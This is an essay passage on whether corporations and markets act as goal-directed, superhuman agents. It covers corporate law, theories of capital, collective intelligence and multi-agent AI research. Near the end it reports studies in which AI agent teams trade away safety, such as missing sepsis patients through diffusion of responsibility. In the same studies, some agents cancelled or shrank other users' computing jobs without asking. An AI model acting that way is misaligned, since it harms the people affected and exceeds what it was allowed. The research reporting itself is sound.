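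Kuipers thinks it unlikely that a company is conscious, and so it can't feel guilt or have a conscience. He also says it has no imagination of its own and relies on people like Jobs for it. He would rather call a company a "legal agent" than a legal person. The agent he describes has goals and considerable means of pursuing them, but it depends on its human members for any moral feeling.

### What the law requires a company to pursue

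If a company has goals, the most obvious one is profit, and many people believe the law requires companies to pursue it. They usually cite *Dodge v. Ford*. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends so that he could build more factories and sell cars more cheaply, and the Dodge brothers, who owned shares, sued him. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court declared that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", in a passage that Kuipers quotes. The court said directors could choose how to pursue that end but could not change it. It ordered the company to pay a large dividend but let the expansion go ahead.

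A Delaware court ruled similarly in 2010, in *eBay v. Newmark*. Craigslist ran most advertisements for free, and the people who controlled it had taken steps to protect its culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The court found that they had breached their duties because they had chosen a for-profit form and so had to "promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders".

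The business judgment rule makes these rulings much less strict than they sound. Courts presume that a board has acted in the company's best interests unless a challenger proves otherwise, and judges don't ask whether a different decision would have earned more. A board can therefore raise wages, clean up a river or turn down a profitable contract, as long as it can connect the decision to the company's long-term value. Kuipers gives the example of a company that owns farmland or coastal property and spends money on fighting climate change. An AI company could likewise defend delaying a release by citing the lawsuits and lost customers that a dangerous product would bring.

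Directors have less freedom when somebody wants to buy the company. In its 1985 *Unocal* decision, the Delaware Supreme Court required a board that resists a takeover to show that the bid threatens the company and that the board's response is reasonable. The board could still consider the effect on employees, customers, creditors and the community. A year later, in *Revlon*, the court held that once a sale is inevitable, the board must get shareholders the highest price. This duty is the closest to the one people mistakenly think directors always have, which is to maximize shareholders' returns.

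The common claim that directors must maximise profit above all else is too strong. Kuipers concludes that a company may legally consider other people and other values if it can justify this by long-term value for shareholders. Ford and the controllers of Craigslist got into legal trouble partly because they were so open about having other purposes. Directors with the same plans would have been much harder to sue if they had claimed the plans would increase future profits.

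The law also generally allows a board to care only about the next quarter, so it permits restraint much more than it requires it. Delaware offers an alternative form, the public benefit corporation, which Anthropic uses. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. Normally only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so the form protects well-meaning directors better than it constrains other directors.

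### Managers with aims of their own

The people who run a company also have their own interests. Suppose its shares trade at $50 and an outsider offers $70. Shareholders would gain $20 a share, but the new owner might dismiss the managers. If the board turns the offer down, it may expect the shares to be worth more than $70 one day, or its members may want to keep their jobs. They will give the first reason in either case. According to Kuipers, this worry about self-interest is behind much of the case law on takeovers.

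Managers (the agents) may not do what shareholders (the principals) hired them to do. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (DeLong, 2025) lists it among the new risks that come with every advance in how people organise themselves. The problem occurs at every level. For example, a salesperson whose bonus depends on the number of contracts may sign customers who will never pay.

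Kuipers also sees a conflict between the shareholders and the company itself. Shareholders who want their money can sell their shares, but if they all sold at once, the company might not survive, so it has to persuade them to leave their wealth in it. He also argues that competition favours companies that accumulate and protect wealth, as evolution favours animals that try to stay alive. On this account, the drive to grow comes from selection and would appear even without court rulings about shareholders.

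A company's goal is then whatever best explains its behaviour over time, which needn't match the goal stated in its charter or by its chief executive. For most large companies, "make money" is a good first guess, since investors and rivals punish those that don't. The guess is less reliable for a company with few rivals and patient owners, because it can spend years serving its managers' vanity, its founder's ideals or its engineers' curiosity.

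### Why a market can work without wanting anything

A market has something like beliefs. The price of tin rises when tin becomes scarce, so it represents something about the world, at least in the loose sense that a thermometer does. It is much harder to say what the market's goal would be.

A market's aim might be the largest possible gain from trade, which was $130 in the bicycle auction. But a system can reliably reach a maximum or minimum without aiming at it. A soap film stretched across a wire frame has no aims, yet it settles into a shape with the least area of any similar shape. Markets also don't always settle, since prices in Scarf's economy of bread, cheese and wine could circle for ever.

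An agent with a goal also tends to try another route when something blocks the first one. If a government caps the price of tin, dealers may start selling it illegally for more. Their own wish for money fully explains this, though the market can seem to have found a way round the law. If the dealers were content with the lower price, nothing else in the market would make them break the law. In a company, by contrast, a new manager who doesn't care about last year's sales target still inherits it, along with a budget and a boss who will ask about it.

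A market can't act as a unit either. It has no bank account, address or contracts. The company that runs a stock exchange has all of these, but its goals are different from the "goals" of the market in shares. Oil producers who form a cartel and stick to their quotas may be a group agent, but the cartel is then one big seller in the market, not the market itself.

The hardest case is a market designed to achieve a goal. In the HyperMarket simulations, designers tuned the trading rules to maximise a score for accurate prices. If learning agents kept adjusting the rules without the designers, the whole system would represent its surroundings, have a target and act to reach it, so it would meet List's definition fairly well. Ordinary markets for wheat or computer chips have nothing that adjusts their rules in this way.

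This difference affects how governments can regulate AI. A government can order a company to withdraw an AI model, and the company can understand the order and comply or appeal, but nobody can give such an order to the market for AI models. If the market is causing the problem, the government has to change the rules or costs that all the companies face, because when only one company stops offering a model, its customers can go to another.

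### Capital that seems to want to grow

The case for attributing an aim to capital goes back to Karl Marx. In *Capital* (1867) he contrasted two uses of money. A peasant who sells corn to buy clothes is finished once he has the clothes. A merchant who spends £100 on cotton and sells it for £110 does so for the extra £10, and he has as much reason to continue at £110 as he had at £100. Marx concluded that value used in this way expands for its own sake and without limit. He also described the capitalist as capital in the form of a person, with consciousness and a will. Even in his account, then, the conscious aims belong to people, though he thought competition gave them little choice about what to want.

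Capital could shift towards faster growth without having any aims of its own. Suppose two people each own $1 million that earns 5% a year. One reinvests everything she earns, and the other spends it. After 50 years she has about $11.5 million and he still has $1 million, so she owns 92% of their combined wealth. That combined wealth grew by 2.5% in the first year and now grows by about 4.6% a year. Neither owner has changed their behaviour; the growth rate rose because the one who reinvests now owns a larger share. Someone who saw only the total might mistake this for capital having developed an aim to grow.

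This tendency is real and may matter as much as a goal would, but it isn't a goal. If a government taxed away the whole 5%, the growth would stop, and the arithmetic alone would produce no attempt to get around the tax. The woman who reinvests might well try to get around it by hiring an accountant or a lobbyist, but she was already an agent.

In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land went much further than Marx, portraying the history of capitalism as an artificial intelligence assembling itself from human resources. In a later passage quoted in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2024), he describes capitalism as promoting itself through itself and adds, "Growth is its essence." He also thinks money gives the economy an intelligence that existed before anyone theorised about it, because every sale assigns a number to something.

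Land's evidence is mostly a feedback loop in which wealth produces the means to produce more wealth. But plenty of loops reinforce themselves without any intelligence. A forest fire, for example, dries out the wood in front of it, which helps it spread. To support his stronger claim, Land would have to show that capitalism as a whole represents its situation and chooses between options, beyond the representing and choosing that investors, companies and governments do.

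The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, made a friendlier version of the claim in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He called the market economy a form of intelligence that explores, evolves and adapts, and he borrowed Land's image of technology and capital as a single machine. Exploring and adapting don't require an aim, since biological evolution does both. So even if markets are intelligent in this sense, it doesn't follow that they have any aim, including abundance for everyone.

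### A formal model of capital

Carissimo and Korecki tried to make such ideas precise with the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. They define Capital as a historical system with agency, embedded in society and embodied in "quantified value and that which pursues its maximization".

The model starts with an agent and an environment. At each step the agent makes an observation and takes an action, and its history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. The agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, based on the history. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, based on the history and the action just taken. For example, a company might observe a rise in orders, buy a machine, and then observe its new costs and sales.

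Capital comes in small, countable units, like cents. Each unit lets whoever controls it observe certain things and take certain actions, and some actions produce new units. An agent of capital controls a set of units, and can be a person, a company, a country or an AI system. Carissimo and Korecki measure an agent's agency by how many units it has. By this measure, a company with $1 billion would have a thousand times the agency of one with $1 million.

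They say that every agent of capital tries to increase its own stock of units. In one version, it maximises the sum of γᵗ × rₜ over all future periods t, where rₜ is the capital it gains in period t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much it values future gains. Suppose an agent can have $100 now or $120 in two periods. With γ at 0.9, the later sum counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × $120, or $97.20, so the agent takes the $100. With γ at 0.95, it counts as $108.30, so the agent waits for the $120.

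The paper gives no evidence that real people or companies behave like this. Carissimo and Korecki assume that capital seeks to accumulate, stating this goal as a proposition. They admit that their definition refers to itself, and they leave checking the model against economic crises and other historical events to future work. The model might fit crises poorly. As written, its rewards are whole numbers and never negative, so accumulated capital can never fall, whereas a real crisis destroys a great deal of capital.

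The goal in the model also belongs to the separate agents, and it isn't necessarily a goal of the whole system. When two airlines fight a price war, each may be trying to increase its own capital while their combined capital shrinks. Carissimo and Korecki do offer some evidence that the whole has "something akin to a will of its own". They argue that most people want to protect the environment and avoid wars, yet capital grows by damaging nature and selling arms. But a system with no will would produce the same result, because each polluter gains from polluting while everyone shares the harm. Carissimo and Korecki also say that capital can grow through investments that improve nature, and that trade does better in peacetime.

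The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. It distinguishes decisions that people reach by calculation from those that rest on qualities that can't be quantified, such as a person's ethical values. It calls capital artificially intelligent only to the extent that calculation drives it, and to that extent it does not attribute intent to capital. It compares prices to the output of a language model, in which a reader can find meaning that nobody intended. The paper is more persuasive about AI's place within capital. A recommendation algorithm uses data about users to make suggestions that keep them watching, which brings in advertising money, and it has no values of its own to interfere with this. As companies hand more decisions to such systems, their behaviour may come closer to the pure accumulation that the paper's model assumes.

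### Information systems without intentions

Cosma Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell accept much of the comparison between markets and AI but reject the conclusion people usually draw from it. Their 2023 essay *Behold the AI shoggoth* described markets and bureaucracies as much older cousins of large language models. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from an H. P. Lovecraft story, and AI researchers had adopted it as a joke about what might lie behind a chatbot's friendly manner. In his longer version of the essay, Farrell wrote that markets, bureaucracies and language models are all shoggoths, but that "none are actually intelligent" or able to make choices on their own behalf.

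Farrell compares markets and companies to a Ouija board, where several people rest their fingers on a pointer that slides about and spells out words. Since nobody feels that they are steering it, it is easy to believe that a spirit is. A market price also results from many people's actions, and nobody chose it. The comparison suits markets well but companies less so, because a company's directors keep minutes, notice when their decisions conflict and can deliberately change course.

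*AI as social technology*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, gives a more exact account of what such systems do. Prices, official statistics and AI models are all coarse-grainings, simplified representations that keep some features of a complicated reality and drop the rest. Macaque troops have them too. The monkeys exchange signals of submission, which add up to a rough consensus about who would win a fight, and each monkey can consult it before picking a quarrel. The troop as a whole thus stores useful information about itself, which we can explain without supposing that it wants anything.

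The best-known statement of the view is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that large models resemble print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know, and that it is a mistake to think of the models mainly as intelligent agents. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing through a machine with thousands of earlier applicants.

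Farrell and colleagues also say that agents such as humans and other animals, unlike these technologies, can perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. This is more demanding than List's definition, which requires goals but not the ability to invent them. A company can arguably do all of these things, though only through its employees, while a market can do none of them, even if the people who trade there can.

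The part about AI has aged less well than the part about markets. Farrell and colleagues accepted that an artificial system could have such abilities one day, but thought that all existing systems were far from having them. Developers have since built language models into agents that work towards a goal over many steps, like those that traded books in Project Swap. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) still cites their view approvingly, but also discusses a famous counterexample, the 37th move in a game by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo put the chance that a human would play that move at one in 10,000, so a summary of what people had already done is unlikely to have contained it. The idea came from games the program had played against itself.

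Farrell and Shalizi's position also seems to conflict with List's, since they deny that bureaucracies have intentions, while he counts states and companies as agents. Much of the conflict goes away if "bureaucracy" means a method, the forms and categories by which an office sorts people, rather than a particular ministry. An organisation might have intentions even though the method it uses can't. Shalizi's own wording is still puzzling, because in a passage that Farrell quotes, he says that these systems have no purpose and yet have "an implacable drive" to expand. The two statements fit together if the drive is like that of the reinvested fortune, a tendency that selection produces without anyone or anything intending it.

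The same distinctions will apply to large groups of AI agents. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this explosion has already begun, partly in populations of agents that copy themselves and work together. Whether such a population has aims of its own depends on how its members are connected. A thousand agents that only trade with one another form a market, and one would have to look for goals in each agent. If they share a plan, keep a common record of their decisions and correct members who depart from the plan, they are much more like a company, and could pursue something that none of them would have chosen alone.

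## How far groups and institutions exceed the best human

A company can have goals and still be bad at reaching them. The second premise, that markets and corporations are superhuman intelligences, is about ability. "Superhuman" could mean anything from doing one task better than one person to doing nearly every task better than anyone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three types of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom requires the whole to vastly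 outperform "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains.

Companies come closest to collective superintelligence, according to the educational website AISafety.info. A phone maker can work out every component of a handset, and a coffee chain can serve customers in thousands of shops at once. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and the site doubts that ten thousand average physicists would have discovered general relativity, as Einstein did. The Einstein example is a guess, since nobody can test it. Even the largest existing companies and markets also fail to meet Bostrom's definition, because it requires a system to vastly outperform all current cognitive systems, and they are among those systems.

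A market also belongs to the collective type, but it can do a narrower range of tasks. The tin market combines what thousands of dealers know about tin, but it can't write a report on tin, whereas a mining company can have an employee write one.

### Division of labour

The simplest way to combine minds is to give people different parts of a job. A hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any of its doctors, and an aircraft maker can employ one engineer who understands engines and another who understands wings. For each part of the job, the group is about as good as its best specialist, so it can do more kinds of work well than any individual could.

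Specialists also become better at their own part than a generalist would. Someone who has spent thirty years on turbine blades probably knows more about them than anyone who had to learn the whole aircraft. But human ability still limits how good the blades can be. Division of labour helps much less with a task that nobody knows how to divide, such as thinking of a good strategy.

### The best of many ideas

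A group that can't divide a problem can still ask everyone for a solution and keep the best one. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, proposed a simple model in which the quality of each person's idea comes from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About two thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120, and about one in 44 scores above 140.

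If one idea scores below x with probability F(x), then n independent ideas all score below x with probability F(x)ⁿ. If scores follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the expected score of the best idea is therefore 100 + 20 × eₙ, where eₙ is the average value of the largest of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With one idea per person, eₙ is about 0.56 for two people and about 3.24 for a thousand.

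| Number of people | Expected score of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

Miles's own simulation gave lower figures, such as 107 for two people and about 135 for a thousand, but these don't fit a standard deviation of 20.

By this measure a group of a thousand is clearly superhuman, since one person would match its average result only about once in 1,700 attempts. But returns diminish quickly. The first 999 extra people add 65 points, and going from a thousand people to all of humanity, eight million times as many, adds only about 63 more. A single mind whose ordinary ideas scored 230 would on average do better than all of humanity working this way.

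The model overestimates groups by assuming that people's ideas are independent. Colleagues who studied at the same universities and read the same journals tend to think of the same things. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best of a thousand ideas would average 146, about the same as the best from 56 independent people. But the model also leaves out conversation, which makes it underestimate groups. People improve one another's ideas and build on old ones, so the model describes choosing a move in a game better than it describes developing a scientific theory over fifty years.

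Science seems to show diminishing returns, though the reason is unclear. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one participant estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The participant blamed poor organisation, arguing that scientists can read only so many papers, so most new work goes unnoticed. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries come first, and gave the example of graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon. Many laboratories could do the earliest graphene experiments, but the ones worth publishing a few years later were extremely difficult. Both explanations fit the trend, and the estimate was informal.

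### Recognising the best idea

Someone also has to pick out the best idea, and Miles regards this as a serious limit on companies. In the same model, if a manager estimates the quality of each idea with a random error whose standard deviation is 20 points, the idea picked from a thousand will score 146 on average instead of 165. With a standard deviation of 40 points, it will score 129, slightly worse than a perfect judge would do with only ten ideas.

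If errors in judging ideas are random, an excellent idea still has some chance of being chosen. Miles is more concerned about ideas that every expert would underrate. When AlphaGo played its 37th move, a commentator thought it was a mistake. A company playing Go in 2016 would probably have rejected that move even if an employee had suggested it.

A group can get round this by testing ideas instead of judging them. An engineer who can't see the flaw in a rocket design will learn that there is one when the rocket explodes, though such tests are expensive. Markets test ideas all the time, and they depend less on any one judge than companies do. If nine investors turn down an inventor and the tenth pays for a prototype, customers may show that the nine were wrong by buying the product. But the tenth investor still has to see that the idea is promising, and the customers have to be able to tell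 that the product is good.

### Parallel work and reaction time

Adding people speeds up some tasks much more than others. Ten people can add up a long list of numbers almost ten times as fast as one person by taking a tenth of the list each. They can't divide up a simulation this way if each second depends on the one before. Most jobs are somewhere in between. If a job takes one person 100 hours, and 10 of those hours are steps that must be done one after another, even a million people will need at least 10 hours.

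Engineers distinguish throughput, the amount of work a system finishes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to deal with a single item. A parcel full of hard disks can carry more data per day than a slow internet connection, but none of the data arrives until the parcel is delivered. Miles thinks companies are similar, in that they can have far higher throughput than an individual but can't have lower latency than their slowest component.

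This is true only of the members who have to take part in a decision. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can step in as fast as any individual could, following procedures that the company may have spent months working out. Target reacts slowly only when it has to think about something new, because the lawyers then wait for the managers and the managers wait for the board. Miles also assumed, for simplicity, that companies don't use AI, but a trading firm's software already reacts much faster than the firm's owners.

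### Experiments with human groups

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects older experiments in which groups mostly did better than individuals. In 1932, Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups solved them much more often. Having more people could explain part of this advantage, because if one person in three can solve a puzzle, four people working separately will include at least one solver about 80% of the time. But the groups also corrected errors. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it.

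Larger groups weren't always better. In a 1952 experiment with problems like the game of twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. All these experiments compared groups with ordinary individuals, who are much easier to beat than the best person in the world.

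Psychologists have also asked whether some groups are more intelligent in general. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this with a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a similar factor for groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A group's score was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence of its members. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and took roughly equal turns in conversation.

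Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from this and later studies in 2017 and found only weak support for a general factor. They argued that the pattern could have other causes, such as some groups not trying very hard at anything. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues published a much larger analysis, covering 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how well members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. This makes the factor more credible than it was after the 2017 critique, though some of the same researchers produced both the original finding and its defence. The factor only ranks groups against other groups, so the top group could still do worse than one brilliant person.

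In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a single game over the internet against everyone who wanted to join. Each side had a day per move. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and the World team, advised by several strong young players, played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd played far above the level of its average voter, and perhaps above that of any of its members, but it didn't surpass the best human. One game is limited evidence, and a better way of combining votes might have helped the crowd.

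### Companies that are less clever than their staff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, cites the Kasparov game in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, where he argues that companies are superhuman only at tasks that many people can work on in parallel, such as designing an airliner. If a company as big as Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little more than choose its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and says companies are usually worse at it than their cleverest employee and often seem worse than their chief executive.

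He also applies a stricter test, which he calls efficiency. A system's estimates are efficient if nobody can predict the direction of their errors. Its actions are efficient if nobody can think of a better way to reach its goals. The share prices of large companies come fairly close to the first standard because anyone who spots an error can profit by trading until it disappears, although the bubbles in Vernon Smith's experiments show that this can fail. The companies themselves meet neither standard. A comment on the AI Impacts page points out that share prices often jump when a company fires its chief executive or gives up a mistake that many investors had known about for years. Those investors had no way to profit from correcting the mistake.

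Another commenter replies that efficiency is relative. A company may be inefficient compared with the stock market but still outmanoeuvre the town council trying to regulate its factory. That relative advantage may be enough to keep regulators from checking the company's work effectively.

Companies also do little to improve their own thinking. Yudkowsky notes that very few have set up internal prediction markets, possibly because the forecasts would embarrass overconfident managers. Companies also can't redesign their employees' brains. So the second premise is true of many tasks that can be divided up, but probably false of strategy, invention and speed of reaction, unless the members are no longer human.

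### Teams of AI agents

A company can't copy its best engineer or make its lawyers think ten times faster, but the owner of an AI model can do similar things with the model. In Miles's model, replacing a thousand average people with a thousand copies of someone whose ideas average 150 would raise the expected best idea from 165 to 215. This assumes the copies have independent ideas, which is doubtful if they all run on the same AI model.

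*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how copying can go wrong. Nine agents with the same information had to spread their requests across a shared resource, and each group could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running OpenAI's Sol averaged 6.00 jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Google's Gemini also did best with different numbers, which seem to have helped by giving the agents a reason to choose differently. The numbers made no difference to a third model, Haiku, which made the same choice every time.

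Agents have done much better at checking mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but it skipped steps that human readers can fill in, and a computer can check a proof only if every step is written out. Mathematicians had expected that job to take years. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote the missing steps in Lean, a programming language for proofs. In 11 days they produced 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, with occasional instructions from one researcher.

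In their first attempts, the agents failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others. Each agent could consult the map to decide what to prove next, and could search descriptions of the theorems already available. An agent can use a proved theorem without reading its proof, much as Hayek's canner can use the price of tin without knowing about the mine. Lean also largely removes the problem of recognising a good answer, since it accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

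More agents may have made the work faster. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the result using a shared database. They took 30 hours, almost nine times faster than before, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). But the second team also ran a newer model, so its size can't account for all of the speedup. A project at Tsinghua University in Beijing gives a cleaner comparison. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the project's proof-writing system was 4.2 times faster when it ran independent tasks in parallel instead of one after another. Extra agents can't do much to speed up work on results that each depend on the one before, and the project's longest chain of such results had 458 levels.

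The largest project of this kind concerned the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians produced the original proof over several decades, and it runs to roughly 15,000 pages. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) calls it one of the "great collective achievements of mathematics". *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to translate the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work turned up 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, which the team had to resolve.

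Comparing 24 days with several decades would be unfair, because the earlier mathematicians had to discover the proof and the agents started with it. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem makes a similar point. He says Claude's result taught us nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Groups of agents have also found new results. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of another famous problem.

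### When several agents do worse than one

Proofs suit teams of agents unusually well because they split into separate parts that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear answer, and do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested AI consultancies and software teams on 12 tasks. These groups were better than single agents at reaching business goals but worse at following ethical rules.

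Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the reason. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445.

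A team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, tended to give up more safety than a single agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, the gap was about 1 point. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. More capable models therefore don't reliably make safer teams, and tests of a single agent may not predict what a team will do.

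Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the sepsis gap on diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, though they explained the news task less well. Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. The researchers tested only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice as the right one. The team's programs did save money, but the instructions had said that a missed case would be fatal.

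The teams in that study shared a goal, like the staff of a company. In *Worse Together*, each agent served a different person, which is more like a market. In one test, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. One Claude Opus 5 agent serving everybody achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't. As the number of researchers grew from 4 to 16, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. Some GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking. The agents could send messages, but computing had no price to make them weigh their own jobs against other people's.

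Paliskara and colleagues found that a leader or clearer rules could remove much of the gap. In a simulated clinic, separate Opus 5 agents found appointments for urgent patients, and rebooked the patients who lost their slots, in 70.5% of cases. With firmer instructions they succeeded in 95.3%, more than the 84.3% for a single agent without those instructions.

Human organisations exist partly because no one person can remember every detail of an airliner. In the clinic, one model could handle all of a morning's callers, as many as 52, and without special instructions it usually did better than a separate agent for each caller. As single models become able to handle larger problems, dividing the work may still save time, but it will less often be necessary.

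## Whether profit tracks public welfare

A capable company may still do more harm than good. The third premise is that what companies pursue differs from public welfare. The best reason to think the difference could be small is a theorem that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s.

### The first welfare theorem

Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if no possible rearrangement would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The first welfare theorem states that a market in which supply equals demand for everything is Pareto efficient if:

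- people can trade everything they care about, including future goods and effects on third parties
- trading is free, and no buyer or seller can influence prices
- buyers and sellers know what they are trading
- everyone would always like at least a little more of something

To prove this, suppose some other arrangement made one person better off and nobody worse off. That person couldn't have afforded her new bundle of goods at market prices, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought something slightly better with the money left over. So the new arrangement costs more in total than the old one. But firms were already earning as much profit as they could, so no possible production plan is worth more at those prices, and the new arrangement can't exist.

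Under these conditions, profit is as good a proxy for public welfare as its defenders believe, even if nobody in the firm is kind or knows what public welfare is. A firm's costs reflect what its materials and labour are worth to others who want them, and its revenue reflects what customers will give up for the product.

The theorem doesn't show that a market will reach the right prices. In Scarf's example economy, prices circled without settling. The theorem also doesn't show that the outcome is fair. If one man owned all the food and everyone else was starving, that could be Pareto efficient, because feeding them would make him worse off.

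### One medicine and two buyers

Suppose a pharmacy has one course of a medicine left. A woman with $1 million wants it for a rash that will clear up by itself in a month, and she would pay up to $2,000. Another woman, who has $1,000, will go blind without it. She would pay up to $600, because she needs the rest for food.

The pharmacy sells the medicine to the rich woman. The result is Pareto efficient because she wouldn't give it up for less than $2,000, which is more than the poor woman has. But the rich woman offered 0.2% of her wealth and the poor woman offered 60% of hers. If those shares measure how much each wants the medicine, the poor woman wants it 300 times as much, but she is outbid because the rich woman has 1,000 times as much money.

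Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain that a perfect market maximises a weighted total of everyone's welfare. The weights depend on what people owned at the start, so someone who begins with little has a low weight. For the same reason, software that saves an hour for a corporate lawyer will usually earn more than software that does so for a village nurse.

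Defenders of markets can cite the second welfare theorem, which states that, under some further assumptions, a society can reach any Pareto efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. If the two women each had $500,500 and offered the same shares of their wealth as before, the sick woman would bid about $300,000 and the other about $1,000. But this defence only works if a government redistributes, and real taxes also change how much people work and save.

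### A factory and a river

The second example concerns people who aren't buyers. A factory sells paint at $100 a tonne, and customers can get the same paint elsewhere at that price. Each extra tonne costs the factory more to make than the last, and the waste from each tonne goes into a river and costs people downstream $30 in lost fish.

| Tonne | Cost to make | Factory's profit | Harm downstream | Profit minus harm |
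|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $40 | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Second | $60 | $40 | $30 | $10 |
| Third | $80 | $20 | $30 | −$10 |
| Fourth | $95 | $5 | $30 | −$25 |

The factory makes all four tonnes because each one is profitable. Its profit is $125 and the harm to its neighbours is $120, so society gains $5. If it stopped at two tonnes, the profit would be $100 and the harm $60, so society would gain $40. The last two tonnes earn the owners $25 but cost the neighbours $60.

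The theorem fails here because nobody trades in the use of the river. If only one fisherman were affected, he could pay the factory, say, $40 to leave out the last two tonnes, and both would gain, but ten thousand people downstream would find such a deal very hard to organise. A government could instead charge the factory $30 a tonne, and the factory would then choose to stop at two.

Externalities can also be good. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) gives the example of an AI tool for scientific discovery, which may benefit society far more than its developer. Companies will tend to build too few such tools and too many that manipulate consumers or invade privacy. The most extreme harmful externality would be a catastrophe that killed people who had never used AI.

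### Market power, missing information and future people

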